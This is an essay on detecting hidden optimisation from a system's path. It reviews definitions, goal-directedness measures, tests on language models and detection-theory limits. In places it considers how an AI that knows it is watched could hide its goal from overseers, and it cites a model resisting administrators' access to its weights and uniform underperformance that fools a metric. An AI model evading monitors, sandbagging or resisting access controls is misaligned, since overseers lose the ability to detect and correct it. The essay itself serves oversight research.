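# Can an optimiser hide from detectors that watch its path?

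## Optimisation as a property of paths

In everyday use, optimisation means making something as good as possible by some standard. Computer scientists use the word for programs that search for the input at which a function takes its lowest or highest value, and engineers use it for improving a process, such as nail production. In AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, the word applies more broadly to anything that steers the world toward a narrow range of outcomes, whether a program, an animal or a building crew. Researchers there would like to recognise such steering from the outside, because they expect much of the danger from powerful AI to come from how strongly it can optimise its surroundings. They have no agreed formal definition. People tend to feel that they know optimisation when they see it, according to *Defining optimization*, a wiki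 page from the research group Dovetail, but it has proved hard to define.

Some accounts of optimisation start from how a system changes over time. A system's state is its complete condition at one moment, and its path, or trajectory, is the sequence of states it passes through. For example, if someone opens a window in a heated room and sees the temperature fall and then climb back to 20 degrees, they learn that the temperature recovers after a disturbance, which a single thermometer reading would not have shown.

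### Flint's definition

Much of the later discussion starts from Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020). Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve toward a small set of states, the target set, from any starting point within a larger set, the basin of attraction. It keeps doing so despite perturbations, which are disturbances that push it off course. The term "basin" comes from the picture of a valley in which a ball rolls to the bottom from wherever someone puts it down. A system pushed out of its basin no longer heads for its old target, and Flint says that such a system "dies".

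Flint applies the definition to whole systems, without trying to separate the optimiser from what it works on. A crew building a house, together with the bricks and the blueprint, forms one optimising system. If someone knocks down a wall, the crew rebuilds it.

The worked example is a program of eight lines that computes the square root of two. It looks for the lowest point of the function

f(x) = (x² − 2)²

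which is zero exactly where x² equals 2. The program holds a running estimate x, starting at 1, computes the slope of f at that point, and moves the estimate a little way downhill:

new x = x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2)

At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the estimate rises to 1.004, then to about 1.008. Close to the root, each step removes about 1.6% of the remaining error, so the error halves about every 43 steps. The program stops once the slope is practically zero.

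Suppose someone opens a debugger in the middle of the run and overwrites the estimate with 3. The slope there is 84, so the next step brings the estimate down to 2.916. The program passes through different values and takes a different number of steps, but the estimate still converges to 1.41421356. Most code doesn't recover like this. Overwriting a central variable in a web server while it handles a request would probably cause a crash or a wrong page.

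Not every first guess works, although Flint writes that it can be any number. With this step size, every start between 0 and about 15.9 leads to +√2, while small negative starts lead to −√2. A start at exactly zero stays there because the slope is zero. Beyond about 22.4 in either direction, each correction overshoots by more than the last and the estimate diverges. The basin is therefore bounded even in this toy case, and its extent depends on whether the target set contains one root or both.

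The program's resilience is also limited to changes in one variable. If the step size changes from 0.001 to −0.001, the program, started at 1, climbs the hump between the two roots and settles at zero. Flint calls this retargetability, meaning that a microscopic change can make the system optimise for something else.

If a satellite is nudged, it enters a slightly different orbit, and nothing draws it back to the old one. A small push has only modest effects on a satellite, whereas shifting one ball on a table of moving billiard balls changes where they all come to rest, but neither system has a target set to which it returns. Later in the essay, Flint gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, a loop into which a system stably settles. This contradicts the earlier treatment, which is correct. A satellite with thrusters and a controller with an assigned orbit does return to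 that orbit, so whether the satellite counts as an optimising system depends on what the analyst includes in the system.

Unlike the satellite, the program shows recovery, meaning that its path returns toward the target set after a disturbance. An orderly path is not a sign of optimisation, because without disturbances the satellite's path is at least as orderly as the program's.

### What a final state leaves out

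Flint set this definition against an earlier one, from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Yudkowsky begins with a ranking of outcomes from worst to best and a probability for each outcome in the absence of any optimisation. Take the outcome that in fact occurred, add up the probabilities of all outcomes at least as good, and convert the total to bits:

optimisation power = −log₂ P(an outcome at least this good)

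*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example with eight equally likely outcomes. Achieving the second best counts as two bits of optimisation, because a quarter of the outcomes are at least that good. Each further bit halves that share.

This measure is attractive because it fits ordinary reasoning about evidence. Chance would match a thirty-bit result about once in a billion tries, so such a result is a good reason to suspect that something other than chance was at work, but only if the ranking comes from somewhere other than the result. Yudkowsky himself points out that any string of thirty coin flips has a probability of about one in a billion, and asks how anyone knows that no mind wanted exactly the string that came up. He answers that a claim about what a mind wants must shorten the description of further observations, which a wish invented to fit a single string does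 not do.

The same trick can be tried with paths. Alex Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, accepts that one could declare whatever path a system followed to be its goal, and so make any system look like a strong optimiser. Disturbing the system rules out such a goal fairly quickly. If the billiard table's goal were its final arrangement, the balls would still end up in that arrangement after a small push on one of them, but they don't.

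A path is more informative than its end because it includes the final state as its last entry, whereas the final state alone doesn't reveal the path. For example, a program that only prints the stored constant 1.41421356 scores exactly as many bits as Flint's program, given the same ranking and default probabilities. Only an observer who tampers with both programs while they run finds out that one corrects itself.

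A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes a related objection by imagining two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but their scores differ enormously because the measure depends only on where the world ends up, not on how it got there. Daniel Filan's bottle cap, which Flint discusses, is another such case. The cap confines water to a tiny part of the space it could otherwise occupy, so a score based on how small that region is could count the cap as an optimiser, even though a water molecule placed outside the bottle would stay outside.

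The two approaches overlap. Yudkowsky also considers disturbances. He holds that describing a system as an optimiser works better than explaining it mechanically when disturbing the system spoils our predictions of its intermediate steps but not our prediction of a narrow final outcome, which is nearly Flint's criterion. Altair extends the score to paths by defining the optimisation between two moments as the number of bits at the later moment minus the number at the earlier one. Suppose we rank the arrangements of three coins by how many show heads. One head scores 0.19 bits, because seven of the eight arrangements do at least as well, and three heads score 3 bits, because only one does. A system that moves from one head to three therefore gains about 2.8 bits. An observer can look for a steady gain of this kind even when nobody disturbs the system.

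Flint's definition covers every path from every point in the basin, under many possible disturbances, but an observer sees only one path or a handful. A single smooth run from 1 to 1.41421356 would look the same if the machine were reading out a stored list of numbers. Path-based detection means inferring from an observed path that a system is optimising, so it always generalises from a few samples to a general tendency.

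### Feedback, persistence and plasticity

The idea is much older than AI safety. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a final condition. They singled out purposeful behaviour that uses negative feedback, in which the remaining distance to the goal continually corrects the movement. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is an example. A clock's behaviour is orderly but not purposeful, because its hands move toward no final condition. They studied only an object's inputs and outputs, and deliberately left its internal structure aside.

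They also described how faulty feedback shows in a path. A machine that chases a moving light and corrects too hard will overshoot, correct even harder the other way, and swing wider and wider until it misses. They compared this to the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands oscillate more and more as they bring a glass of water to the mouth.

Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would use tracking data to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think about purpose as closing a gap.

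Philosophers of biology developed this idea further. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, reviews Ernest Nagel's 1977 version, which rests on two marks of goal-directedness. Plasticity means that a system can reach its goal by different routes and from different starting points. Persistence means that it keeps to its goal under outside disturbance by making compensating internal adjustments. Nagel's example is how the body keeps the water content of blood near 90%. Plasticity corresponds roughly to Flint's broad basin and persistence to recovery.

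Nagel added a further condition meant to exclude cases that follow from simple physical law, such as a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Okasha finds the condition somewhat obscure. Flint does without it and counts the marble as an optimiser, though a weak one compared with, say, a ball attended by a robot. This works as a definition, but a detector based on it would have to flag even thermostats.

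### Objections to the definition

A long review posted beneath *The ground of optimization* complains that the essay contains little that is new. Mathematicians who study dynamical systems (systems whose state changes over time by a fixed rule) already call a set of states that draws in its surroundings an attractor, and Flint concedes this link in the introduction. The reviewer adds that the phrase about disturbances is redundant, because a system that is still inside its basin will by definition go to the target. This is mathematically correct, but the phrase is useful because it describes a test for whether a basin exists. Observers cannot see a basin, and they learn that there is one only when something moves the system around inside it.

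The same reviewer's more serious complaint is that the definition omits learning. On this view, an agent can steer a whole class of worlds toward an outcome without knowing beforehand which of them it is in. Without that requirement, the risk from "optimisation" includes pandemics and runaway global warming, which call for quite different remedies. Altair's reply to this sort of worry is that agents are a special kind of optimiser, and it makes sense to understand the general kind first. That seems a fair defence of the definition, though it leaves the definition unable to pick out the dangerous cases. The reviewer does not mention that learning also matters for detection, because a system that cannot learn, such as a ball in a valley, cannot find out that it is being watched.

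Some programs calculate an optimum directly. To minimise a simple bowl-shaped function, a program can differentiate it symbolically, solve for the point where the slope is zero, and print the result. It has no running estimate that moves toward the answer, and overwriting an intermediate value ruins the calculation. By Flint's standard, this program is not an optimising system in the way the square-root program is, although it does the same job, arguably better.

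Rosenblueth and colleagues met this difficulty in animals. A snake strikes at a frog too fast to guide the strike by sight once it has begun. They still counted the strike as purposeful, reasoning that signals from the goal must have directed it at some time, if only before it started. They also observed that continuous feedback works better, particularly when the goal moves. This suggests that in a noisy and changing world, a system that plans once and takes no further observations will often miss, so most systems that reliably reach difficult targets will have to make corrections along the way. But if a system searches internally and then acts once, accurately, an observer would still see very little recovery.

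### Systems that know they are watched

Nagel rejected the view that an internal program makes behaviour goal-directed, partly because we cannot observe the program. Okasha objects that this confuses what makes a thing goal-directed with how we can tell that it is. The same distinction applies to Flint's definition, which may be correct about what an optimising system is even if paths are a poor guide to whether a particular system is one.

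The difference hardly matters for trees and torpedoes. The 1943 essay draws its examples from amoebas, snakes, bloodhounds and cats, none of which has any reason to move differently when a scientist is observing it. The pilot in Wiener's tracking data did have a reason, since flying unpredictably helps a pilot under fire, but he does not appear in the essay. A capable AI system would be in the pilot's position. It might know that observers record its path and look for recovery and steady progress, but it also relies on these to reach its target. Can it suppress these signs and still reach the target, and if so, how much of the target must it give up?

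## How a goal is inferred from a path

An observer has to infer a system's goal, if it has one, from what the system does. In a passive test, the observer compares competing explanations of the recorded path to find which predicts it best. In an active test, the observer disturbs something and watches for a correction. Most of the passive tests below adapt inverse reinforcement learning, a family of techniques that use an agent's actions to infer which reward it is pursuing. These techniques assume that the system is an agent, but an observer looking for hidden optimisation doesn't know whether it is.

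### Agent or device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people can predict a thing's behaviour from its mechanics, as they do with planets, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, as they do with animals. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola of a falling stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. The agent description works better for AlphaGo's policy network, the part of DeepMind's Go program that proposes moves. The network only reacts to the board position, but a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts well. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description, "start heating if the room is too cold", is about as simple as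 the goal, "keep the room near the set temperature".

Orseau and colleagues turn this into a calculation. A device is a system that the observer describes by a rule from inputs to outputs. An agent is a system that the observer describes by a goal, plus the assumption that it usually does what serves the goal. The observer begins by giving each description a probability of one half, and then applies Bayes' rule:

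P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

The hard part is computing the two probabilities on the right. The experiments do this in a small grid world, where a yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons.

For the device description, the observer assumes that each move depends only on the previous move and on what occupies the cell ahead (a wall, nothing, or one of the balloons). That makes 24 contexts and about 280 trillion deterministic rules. The observer can learn without listing these rules, by starting with all four moves equally likely in each context and counting the moves made there. If the triangle has made the same move on all n earlier visits to a context, the predicted probability of that move is (n + 1)/(n + 4). A repetitive path therefore soon becomes easy to predict.

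For the agent description, the observer takes each balloon in turn as the goal, works out the best moves from every cell, and counts how often the triangle made one of them. The calculation averages over all possible error rates, so the triangle can still count as an agent if it sometimes makes poor moves.

The table reports each result as surprise, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a description assigns to the path. Lower surprise means a better fit, and each unit of difference between two descriptions multiplies the odds in favour of the better one by about 2.7.

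| Path of the triangle | Surprise, device | Surprise, agent | Odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | about 940 to 1 for agent |
| To the blue balloon by a detour | 83.53 | 72.04 | about 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Changes balloon midway, agents may switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | about 700 trillion to 1 for agent |
| Same path, agents may not switch goals | 64.49 | 92.14 | about a trillion to 1 for device |
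| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | about 12 to 1 for device |

Inefficiency alone evidently doesn't hide a goal. The detour took 66 steps where the shortest route takes 36, but it still gave much stronger evidence of a goal than the straight run did, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and a path is unlikely to end there without a goal.

The two rows about changing balloons, which share the same path, are more worrying for anyone who wants to rely on such a test. If the observer considers only agents that always keep one goal, the triangle looks like a very poor pursuer of any balloon, and the test favours the device description by an enormous margin. If the observer allows a small and shrinking chance of a new goal at each step, the test favours the agent description by an even larger margin. An observer can therefore be almost certain and still wrong because the right kind of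 agent was missing from the list.

The method also fails on the random walk, because it has no category for noise. It assigns the path a 92% probability of coming from a device, even though pure chance would give those 100 moves a surprise of 138.6 (100 times the natural logarithm of 4), lower than under either description.

In their general theory, Orseau and colleagues count every computable rule as a possible device and give each a prior probability of 2^(−length), where the length is that of the shortest program for it in bits. This favours simple explanations, and in the long run it predicts almost as well as the true rule. But these rules include programs that simulate an agent pursuing a goal, so describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, however long the observer watches. The difference between agents and devices therefore matters mainly to observers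 who can't compute everything. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalises long computations, or one that reflects the observer's own limits.

### Explaining a suspicious outcome

Altair also uses prior probabilities, in his case to rule out goals that an observer invents to fit a path. In another *Draft*, on detecting optimisation, he considers a coin that lands heads twenty times in a row, which a fair coin does about once in a million tries.

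Suppose an observer thinks that one coin in a thousand always lands heads and the rest are fair. After twenty heads in a row, the coin is about a thousand times more likely to be the kind that always lands heads than to be fair. A coin that always produces one particular jumbled sequence would fit that sequence perfectly, but its prior probability is so small that it cancels this advantage. Similarly, an optimiser explains a path well only if its goal was reasonably likely before anyone saw the outcome.

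Altair makes "reasonably likely" precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. An outcome with a short program has a pattern that needs explaining. For example, a run of coin flips that spells out the binary digits of pi looks random to most people, but they stop believing the coin is fair once they recognise the digits. Altair also argues that real optimisers will tend to have compressible goals, because a goal stored inside an optimiser must be much smaller than the world that contains it.

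I think this is more useful as an account of what we do when we get suspicious than as a practical detector. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so a real observer has to use a weaker method of finding patterns, which would miss patterns like the one in the pi example. Compressible outcomes also arise without anything we would call a hidden goal, as when water freezes into a crystal. Altair suggests also checking whether the process keeps maximising the same thing in other environments and whether its internal structure looks built for steering.

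### A graded score

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between agent and device with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The better we can predict a decision by supposing that the system is optimising a particular utility function (a numerical rating of outcomes), the more goal-directed the decision is toward that function.

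In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The observer first chooses which variable to treat as the decision, here the mouse's direction, and which outcome the mouse might be trying to influence, here whether it gets the cheese (+1) or misses it (−1).

Next, the observer needs a model of what a cheese-seeking mouse would do. Not all goal-directed mice are competent, so there is one model for each level of success. Each is the most random behaviour that achieves that level, since anything less random would build in extra assumptions. "Maximum entropy" refers to this randomness. In the mouse's case the models all have the form

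P(direction) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of that direction)

where β measures rationality. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it takes the better direction more and more reliably.

The observer then finds the β that best predicts the real mouse. Here it is ln 2, which gives an 80% chance of going toward the cheese. The average log-probability of the mouse's actual moves under this model is −0.50, whereas a coin-flip guess would get −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the most that a choice between two options allows. For a longer task the definition adds up the same quantity over all decisions:

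MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [log P_β(decision) − log(1/number of options)]

The score drops quickly as behaviour gets noisier. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 60% of the time scores only 0.02, or 3% of the maximum of 0.69. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the maximum score, because its consistent avoidance isn't accidental either.

If the observer doesn't know the utility function, they can search a class of functions and take the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues also prove a result that helps observers who can't wait for the final outcome. If a decision affects a distant outcome only through certain intermediate variables, the system is at least as goal-directed toward those variables as toward the outcome. An agent that aims at an outcome next week must therefore also appear to aim at the intermediate variables tomorrow, provided the observer records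 them.

They tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and earns +10 in the goal square at the top right, −10 on the cliff squares between them and −1 everywhere else, while wind sometimes blows it one square toward the cliff. One experiment replaced a growing share of the agent's best moves with random ones:

| Share of random moves | MEG for the stated reward | MEG for the best-fitting reward |
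| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |

In the other experiment, which used fully optimal agents, the agent with a one-square goal scored 37.8 for the stated reward. With only 10% random moves, the score fell to 2.4. This is probably because an agent pursuing this reward would almost never step off the cliff, so each random step over the edge counts heavily against the hypothesis. But the score stayed at 26.1 when the observer was free to look for any reward that fits, so noise hid the goal much less well from this observer than from one testing a single exact hypothesis.

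The experiment with optimal agents varied how easy the task was, by extending the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the stated reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and 16.8, then rose slightly to 18.9. Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying. The score for the best-fitting reward stayed between 32 and 35 throughout, because the agents always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked like pursuers of a narrower, harder goal. (For the one-square goal this score was 34.3, below the 37.8 for the stated reward. A true maximum over a class that included the stated reward could not be lower, but the search algorithm guarantees only a lower bound.)

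Recordings of a system's behaviour are not enough to calculate MEG. The observer doesn't have to disturb the system, but does need to run other policies in the same environment to find out what they would achieve. The score also depends heavily on the choice of variables. Every deterministic system is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it outputs is uninformative. If a system is aiming at something that nobody thought to measure, its score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that a low score means a lack of evidence for goals and doesn't show that the system has none.

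Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look for a measure that takes less computation. They generate some policies at random and others by optimising for a randomly chosen reward, then train a classifier to tell them apart. The more likely a policy is to have come from the second group, the more goal-directed it is considered. In toy worlds with ten states and four actions, the most useful feature was whether a policy stays in one state, and the classifier rated policies that keep moving as more goal-directed. This makes sense for agents that are still moving toward a goal, but it would be a poor guide to a system that has reached its goal and is staying there.

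### Ability and effort

All these scores mix up trying with succeeding. A weak player who desperately wants to win at chess may move no better than a strong one who is bored. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing each model with its own abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

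A score of 0 means the model did no better than chance, and 1 means it made full use of its abilities, so a model with poor abilities can still score 1.

The tasks involve stacking blocks in a text-based world. In one, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error of about 10%. To test how well the model measures, Everitt and colleagues gave it a separate task where it only had to estimate one block's height. They then simulated a model that makes errors of that size and picks the two blocks that seem tallest.

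Suppose there are four blocks. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the best two make one of 17 cm. If a model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm but actually averages 16.2 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

The other tasks were dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, physically building such towers, and building them without knowing the block heights in advance. The evaluation covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs of each task for three, four and five blocks, and 10,000 simulations per setting. Most models scored below 1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block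 several times, but then measured each only once.

The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but didn't close the gap. To check whether long transcripts confuse the models, Everitt and colleagues gave the Gemini models the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the combined task, so length was not the main explanation. The runs date from March and April 2025 and left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about current systems, though the method can still be applied to them.

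The method has two weaknesses as a way to find hidden goals. It measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, so a low score could reflect low effort, a trained habit of brevity, or pursuit of a different goal. It also assumes that the model performs at its full ability in the small tasks. A model that underperformed equally in the small tasks and the large one would get a perfect score.

### The thermostat problem

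These difficulties can remain even when an optimiser makes no attempt to hide, because its record can still look as though no optimisation is taking place.

In a simplified model, a room's temperature is the sum of the outdoor temperature and the warming from a heater. A perfect thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees. As the outdoor temperature rises from 0 to 10 degrees, the heater's contribution falls from 20 degrees to 10. Someone who records the room temperature sees a flat line, as they would in a deep cellar with no heater.

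If we also record the heater's output, we see it halve over the day while the room temperature stays the same. The two show no correlation, so a naive analyst would conclude that the heater has no effect on the room. The outdoor temperature shows no correlation with the room temperature either. The only strong relationship is between the heater's output and the outdoor temperature, which move in exactly opposite directions. Economists call this Friedman's thermostat, after Milton Friedman, who compared a central bank that keeps prices stable to a thermostat. If the bank does its job perfectly, the money supply will seem unrelated to inflation.

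Real thermostats are imperfect, so one might hope to find the missing correlation in the small remaining wobbles. Richard Kennaway, who has written on causation without correlation, showed that this hope can fail too. Many controllers keep adjusting their output in proportion to the remaining error:

rate of change of heating = k × (20 − room temperature)

Over a recording of length L, the average of the heating multiplied by its own rate of change equals

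(final heating² − initial heating²) / 2L

A heater has a maximum output, so the numerator of this fraction stays bounded while the denominator keeps growing. The average rate of change shrinks toward zero for the same reason. As the record gets longer, the correlation between heating and its own rate of change therefore approaches zero, and so does the correlation between heating and room temperature, even though the heater keeps the room warm.

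An observer who records the weather, the heater and the room could still suspect a thermostat because the heating closely tracks the weather. But a heater controlled by an outdoor sensor alone would produce the same relationship. The two systems behave differently only when something unusual happens indoors, such as a guest opening a window.

Good control also leaves the passive tests with little evidence. MEG averages over the situations a system actually meets, and a well-controlled room is rarely cold, so the record contains few moments when the thermostat's response would be informative.

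### Testing for control

The remedy is to cause the unusual event on purpose. William Powers, an engineer who developed a theory of behaviour as control, described a procedure he called the test for the controlled variable. It goes roughly as follows.

1. Guess a variable that the system may be keeping steady.
2. Work out how much a given disturbance would change that variable if nothing were controlling it.
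3. Apply the disturbance, gently enough that the system could counteract it.
4. Measure the actual change. If it matches the prediction, the system isn't controlling this variable, so start again with another guess.
5. If the change is much smaller than predicted, look for the action that cancelled it.
6. Check that the system can sense the variable. If it can't, or if blocking its view of the variable makes no difference, the guess was wrong.
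7. Repeat with other disturbances until the system resists everything that should move the variable and ignores everything that shouldn't.

In the room, an observer might let in enough cold air to lower the temperature by 10 degrees if there were no heating. If the temperature falls by only 0.1 degrees, something has cancelled 99% of the disturbance, and the observer can find out what by inspecting the boiler. The last two steps can refine the guess. If the observer warms the thermostat's sensor with a lamp, the heating switches off and the rest of the room goes cold. This shows that the thermostat controls the temperature at its sensor rather than in the whole room, which a steady temperature record alone could not show.

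The second step also excludes the marble in a bowl, which is an optimising system under the definition in *The ground of optimization*. A marble rolls back when someone pushes it, but the observer can predict this from gravity and the shape of the bowl, without assuming any control, so the marble fails the test. However, the observer needs a good model of what would happen without control, and such a model is hard to get for an AI system working among people and other software.

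Everitt and colleagues tried something similar on language models. They asked each model to build a tower of 15 blocks, made the tower collapse once it reached a certain height, and recorded whether the model started again or gave up. Apart from the Gemini models, the models ranked in the same order as on the main tasks. But the observers knew what the model was supposed to build. If the goal were hidden, they would first have to guess what to disrupt.

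An observer can also change how actions lead to outcomes. In *Discovering Agents* (2023), Zachary Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock may happen to be the perfect size for reducing the flow of water through a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. This is a more demanding test than recovery from a push. If someone rewired a heater so that switching it on cooled the room, an ordinary thermostat would keep cooling the room, while a person at the controls would soon work out what had happened. The test therefore comes closer to requiring the learning that a reviewer found missing from Flint's definition.

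MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, object that the formal version of that paper's approach requires the analyst to label some variables as "mechanisms" without a clear rule for doing so. The same mouse counts as an agent only with these labels. They also concede that MEG lacks an attractive feature of the older approach, because it scores behaviour only under the conditions in which the observer recorded it. They suggest combining the two by applying MEG to a system's behaviour under interventions, but leave this to future work.

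### Is there a fact of the matter?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Every measure compares a system with a formal model of goals and agents, and in their view the result describes how well the system fits the model rather than a property the system has on its own.

Much of their case concerns how finely to specify a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and cream cheese might do. It may want to eat the cheese now, or to stop another mouse from having it. A path toward the cheese fits all of these goals, and adding a condition to any description of a goal always yields another candidate. They add that looking inside the system doesn't settle which goal it has, since very different internal states can serve the same goal.

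MacDermott and colleagues also describe cases in which MEG seems to break down. If a mouse will fall into a black hole whichever way it turns, moving at random gets it there as well as any other strategy, so random and optimal behaviour look the same. I don't find this very damaging. If MEG measures evidence, as they say, a score of zero out of a possible zero just means that the situation could not have provided any.

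A goal is harder to infer in their example with two mice. One mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese and has to work out whether it is bluffing or just has a bad sense of smell. To do so, the first mouse must consider what the second believes about it, including what the second believes about the first's beliefs, and the calculation soon becomes intractable. MEG avoids this by assuming a single agent in an environment that doesn't reason about that agent. But an overseer and an AI system that knows it is being watched are in the same position as the two mice, so the assumption fails in the case that matters here.

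The best reply to the general argument is that a measurement can depend on a frame of reference without being arbitrary. A car's speed also depends on what we measure it against, and speed cameras still work because everyone agrees to measure against the road. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective, but two observers who agree on the grid, the balloons and the priors will calculate the same odds. Whether the triangle's next move matches a prediction also doesn't depend on who made the prediction. Altair goes further and thinks optimisation is almost always objective in the sense that humans and aliens would both feel that certain paths needed explaining.

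An overseer also doesn't have to distinguish between all the candidate goals in the cheese example. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a language model that tries to block administrators' access to its weights, the numbers that define it. It would be enough to know that the model resists each attempt to restore access, whether it values the weights for their own sake or as a means to something else. Active tests, such as swapping the cheese for cream cheese, can also separate some of the candidate goals. Rajcic and Søgaard accept much of this. They are open to using the measures as heuristics if researchers state their modelling assumptions and apply the measures only where those assumptions are reasonable. For predicting systems in general, they would rather run realistic simulations with many agents and watch what happens.

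I think this settles the dispute for mice and thermostats, which have no information about the observer's chosen frame, but it is less reassuring for a system that does. One version of the test failed on the triangle that changed balloons midway because the observer's list of agents was too short. That failure was accidental, but a capable optimiser could look for such gaps deliberately. How much room it would have to hide depends on what its overseers expect to see when there is no hidden goal.

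## What it means for a path to look ordinary

Overseers can recognise unusual behaviour only if they know roughly what usual behaviour would be. A reference distribution makes this expectation exact by giving a probability for each path the system might take if it had no hidden goal. Whether a path looks ordinary depends on this distribution and on the tests the overseers can run. Someone who checks only a vehicle's average speed might miss an odd route that someone with a map would notice.

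Suppose a delivery robot can take two equally quick routes, one along the canal and one past the station. Without a hidden goal, it would pick one at random each time. Ten trips in a row past the station would look suspicious for the same reason as Altair's run of heads: a hidden interest in the station would make them much more likely. A useful test therefore compares the reference with some alternative.

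The reference also has to cover whole paths, because each step can look normal while the sequence does not. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, 2009), a paper on hiding the existence of a message, gives an example from computer networks. Computers send data in packets that are numbered consecutively. If a sender transmitted only odd-numbered packets, no single packet would look wrong, but a guard would soon become suspicious. The paper therefore defines the reference as a distribution over entire sequences, which can include actions and their timing, such as an extra half-second pause between the words of a speech.

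### False alarms, misses and relative entropy

Now suppose that a robot with a hidden interest in the station goes that way 60% of the time. An observer who knows this can calculate how much better the hidden goal explains a path than the reference does:

likelihood ratio = P(path | hidden goal) / P(path | reference)

Each trip past the station multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each trip along the canal multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Seven station trips out of ten give a ratio of about 1.8, which is weak evidence. The odds that Orseau and colleagues calculated for agents against devices are the same kind of ratio.

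In a likelihood-ratio test, the observer raises an alarm whenever the ratio exceeds some threshold. The observer may raise a false alarm about a system with no hidden goal, or miss a system that has one. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Neyman and Pearson proved that no other test has fewer misses at the same rate of false alarms.

After a single delivery, the observer's best rule is to raise an alarm if the robot went past the station. This rule has a false alarm rate of 50% and a miss rate of 40%, which sum to 0.9. The sum would be 0 for a perfect test and 1 for an observer who always or never raises an alarm.

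Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, use the general rule behind these numbers. They study a sender who hides a radio signal in background noise while a warden listens. For the best possible test,

false alarms + misses = 1 − total variation distance

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. For one delivery it is 0.1, the difference between 60% and 50%. Bash and colleagues assume the warden knows both distributions, so an observer who knows less can't do better.

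The total variation distance is awkward to calculate for long paths, so researchers often use relative entropy instead. It is the average log-ratio between the two probabilities of a path:

D = Σ P(path | reference) × ln [P(path | reference) / P(path | hidden goal)]

For one delivery this is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02. The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Relative entropy is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and over independent steps it simply adds up, which matters a great deal for long records. Pinsker's inequality connects it to the errors:

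false alarms + misses ≥ 1 − √(D/2)

With 0.02 nats, the square root is 0.1, so the error rates of any test must sum to at least 0.9. For the single delivery, the lowest achievable sum is almost exactly 0.9.

Pinsker's inequality becomes useless at 2 nats, where it allows a sum of zero. *On f-Divergences* (2018) compares it with the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, which replaces √(D/2) with √(1 − e^(−D)) and gives the stronger limit above about 1.594 nats. Taking whichever is stronger gives these floors:

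| Relative entropy (nats) | Lowest possible sum of error rates | Inequality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.90 | Pinsker |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | Pinsker |
| 1 | 0.29 | Pinsker |
| 2 | 0.07 | Bretagnolle-Huber |
| 5 | 0.003 | Bretagnolle-Huber |

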